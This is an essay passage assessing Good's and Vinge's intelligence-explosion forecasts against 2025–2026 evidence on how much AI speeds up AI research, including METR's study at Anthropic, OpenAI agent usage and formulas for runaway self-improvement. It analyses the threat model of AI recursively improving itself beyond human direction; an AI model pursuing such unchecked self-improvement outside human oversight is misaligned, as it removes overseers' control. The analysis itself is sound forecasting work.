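Hardware didn't level off as Vinge had feared in 1993, at least not in the way that mattered. Single processors stopped getting much faster in about 2005, but designers turned to large numbers of processors working in parallel, which Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine to use.

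### How much AI speeds up AI research

An experiment in early 2025 suggested that AI slowed down experienced developers of open-source software. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower.

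METR couldn't properly repeat the trial with newer models. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The developers who stayed away were probably those AI helped most, so the new data would understate the gain. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but couldn't say by how much.

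Surveys of staff are easier to carry out but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used to assess the risks of automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed. The 2025 trial had shown how far people can misjudge their speed.

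Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

Kwa estimated what the figure meant for research, assuming that a researcher used to spend half the time writing code and that the value of the research depends equally on the code and on everything else. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, the value of the research rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The answer hardly changes if code can partly replace the other work, or if each is of little use without the other.

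The assumption that every line is as useful as before matters more. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and for smaller gains on the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, though some colleagues disagreed with the method.

Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. In a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa cites, the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour is how much faster the researchers work. If AI makes them 2.8 times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to make them about 3.5 times as fast.

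### The study inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks examining the company's internal records and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results:

- **Pace.** Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.
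- **Other ways of counting.** Different choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.
- **Cause.** METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the cause.
- **Autonomy.** AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

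The study measured progress on well-specified tasks, which suit AI better than open-ended research does. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its figure for AI's share.

Still, not everyone in the field had expected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in its public August report but called a higher figure plausible in the private version. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

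Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger gain for each researcher. Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

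Her estimate is four times Kwa's, though his is from an earlier quarter and covers only coding help. She notes that staff at Anthropic report a gain of about twelve times, but METR itself has criticized such surveys, which is a reason not to count this as much support.

Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more computers for their experiments. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run more experiments without spending more on training its main models. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased its experimental computing in step with the help from AI, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half, and much of the speed-up came from spending on computers.

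At OpenAI, too, AI agents help on a large scale while people direct the work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every human working day. Vinge had said in 1998 that the Singularity was probably approaching if the best research groups no longer had severe shortages of scientists and engineers. But at OpenAI, somebody had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little of the high-level planning.

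### Could software alone run away?

In the purest version of Good's intelligence explosion, machines improve their own programs on the computers they already have. Companies could keep speeding up AI research for years by buying more computers, but that would be a different process.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of what that would take. If AI becomes twice as good a researcher but has no extra hardware for experiments, research goes about 1.46 times as fast. A runaway then requires each redesign to be less than 1.46 times as hard as the last. In the second row of the table, each redesign is 1.5 times as hard as the last, so there is no runaway, and the first three redesigns take 10, 10.2 and 10.5 years.

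Nobody knows how quickly the job gets harder in practice. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is an impressive example of AI improving the process that makes AI. But Mythos Preview probably couldn't speed up its own finished code by another factor of 52, and a runaway needs gains that continue in this way.

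Cotra's point about easy ideas running out gives some reason to expect a runaway. Researchers working at double the pace use up those ideas faster, so they need more and more help to maintain it. Anthropic seems to have kept its pace up for a year, so either its tools improved quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty or the extra computing power did. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. To separate the two causes, a company would have to freeze its hardware and see whether research still sped up, and no company has an incentive to try.

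A doubling of the pace also isn't unusual enough to prove that a runaway has begun. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on a similar index became about twice as fast in early 2024, when AI was contributing much less to research. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A good new method can raise the pace just once, but in a runaway the pace would have to keep rising.

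Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that year. So by December 2026, Hanson's example of Moore's law no longer describes AI research well, because better tools seem to be making progress faster. But people still set the direction and companies still supply more hardware, so no one has yet shown that machines can keep the process going by themselves.

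### The dates

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, but nobody did. Since he was stating a degree of belief, a single miss doesn't show that he was unreasonable. Someone who gives a 55 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen has done only slightly worse than someone who gave it 50. But if Good meant 55 per cent, he should have given a later date nearly as much weight, and he still badly underestimated the difficulty, since no machine met his definition even a quarter of a century after his deadline.

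Vinge wrote in his abstract that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. In the text he predicted that they would actually create it in that time. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge named specific years to avoid "relative-time ambiguity". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

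| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | End of 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | March 2023 | Unsettled |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence itself | March 2023 | Wrong |
| Vinge: not before 2005 and not after 2030 | End of 2030 | Right about 2005, open about 2030 |

The second forecast is unsettled because "means" is vague. If somebody eventually runs a superhuman mind on computers from 2023, Vinge's defenders can say that people had the means but didn't know how to use them.

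By the end of 2026, machines had surpassed people in some of the hardest intellectual work. In May, The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October, according to The New York Times, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

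But an ultraintelligent machine must also surpass people at designing machines. METR's finding about autonomy and OpenAI's figures on human intervention both concern this work. On the evidence available in 2026, no publicly known machine is ultraintelligent yet.

People who run AI laboratories expect the gap to close soon. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an artificial general intelligence that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. The Free Press Journal reported in October that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years.

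Both forecasts are for machines that match people, whereas Vinge predicted machines that surpass them. If Hassabis's later date is right, AGI would arrive in about October 2029, little more than a year before the end of Vinge's range. More would have called that too short a time to reach the superhuman level, but he was imagining a machine about as good as a person at everything. Today's machines are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so one that matched people at its weakest skills would already surpass them at many others. The last step may therefore be shorter than More supposed.

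Vinge will have been right about the date if, by 31 December 2030, some machine outperforms the best people across intellectual work, including deciding which questions are worth studying. One practical test is whether it can take over an AI laboratory's research, from choosing the first idea to finishing a better successor, so well that people couldn't improve the result by stepping in. A network or a person with amplified intelligence would also count, since Vinge allowed for both.

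Proofs and high test scores wouldn't be enough to show that Vinge's Singularity had arrived. In 1993 he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he still placed the Singularity in the future. A mathematician with a 2026 model therefore wouldn't count as an amplified superhuman on those grounds alone, though some people might argue otherwise.

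If people in January 2031 still have to choose the research questions and correct the machines' work, Vinge's forecast will have failed, even if the machines excel at every well-defined task. If a superhuman machine arrives in 2032, his forecast will have missed narrowly, and by much less than Good's did.

The date of the first superhuman machine also wouldn't settle whether intelligence runs away. To find out, people could measure how long the next few gains of similar size take. If the intervals keep shrinking without continual additions of hardware, Vinge was right about the runaway too. If the machine arrives in 2029 but its successors appear at regular intervals, he will have been right about the date but not the runaway.
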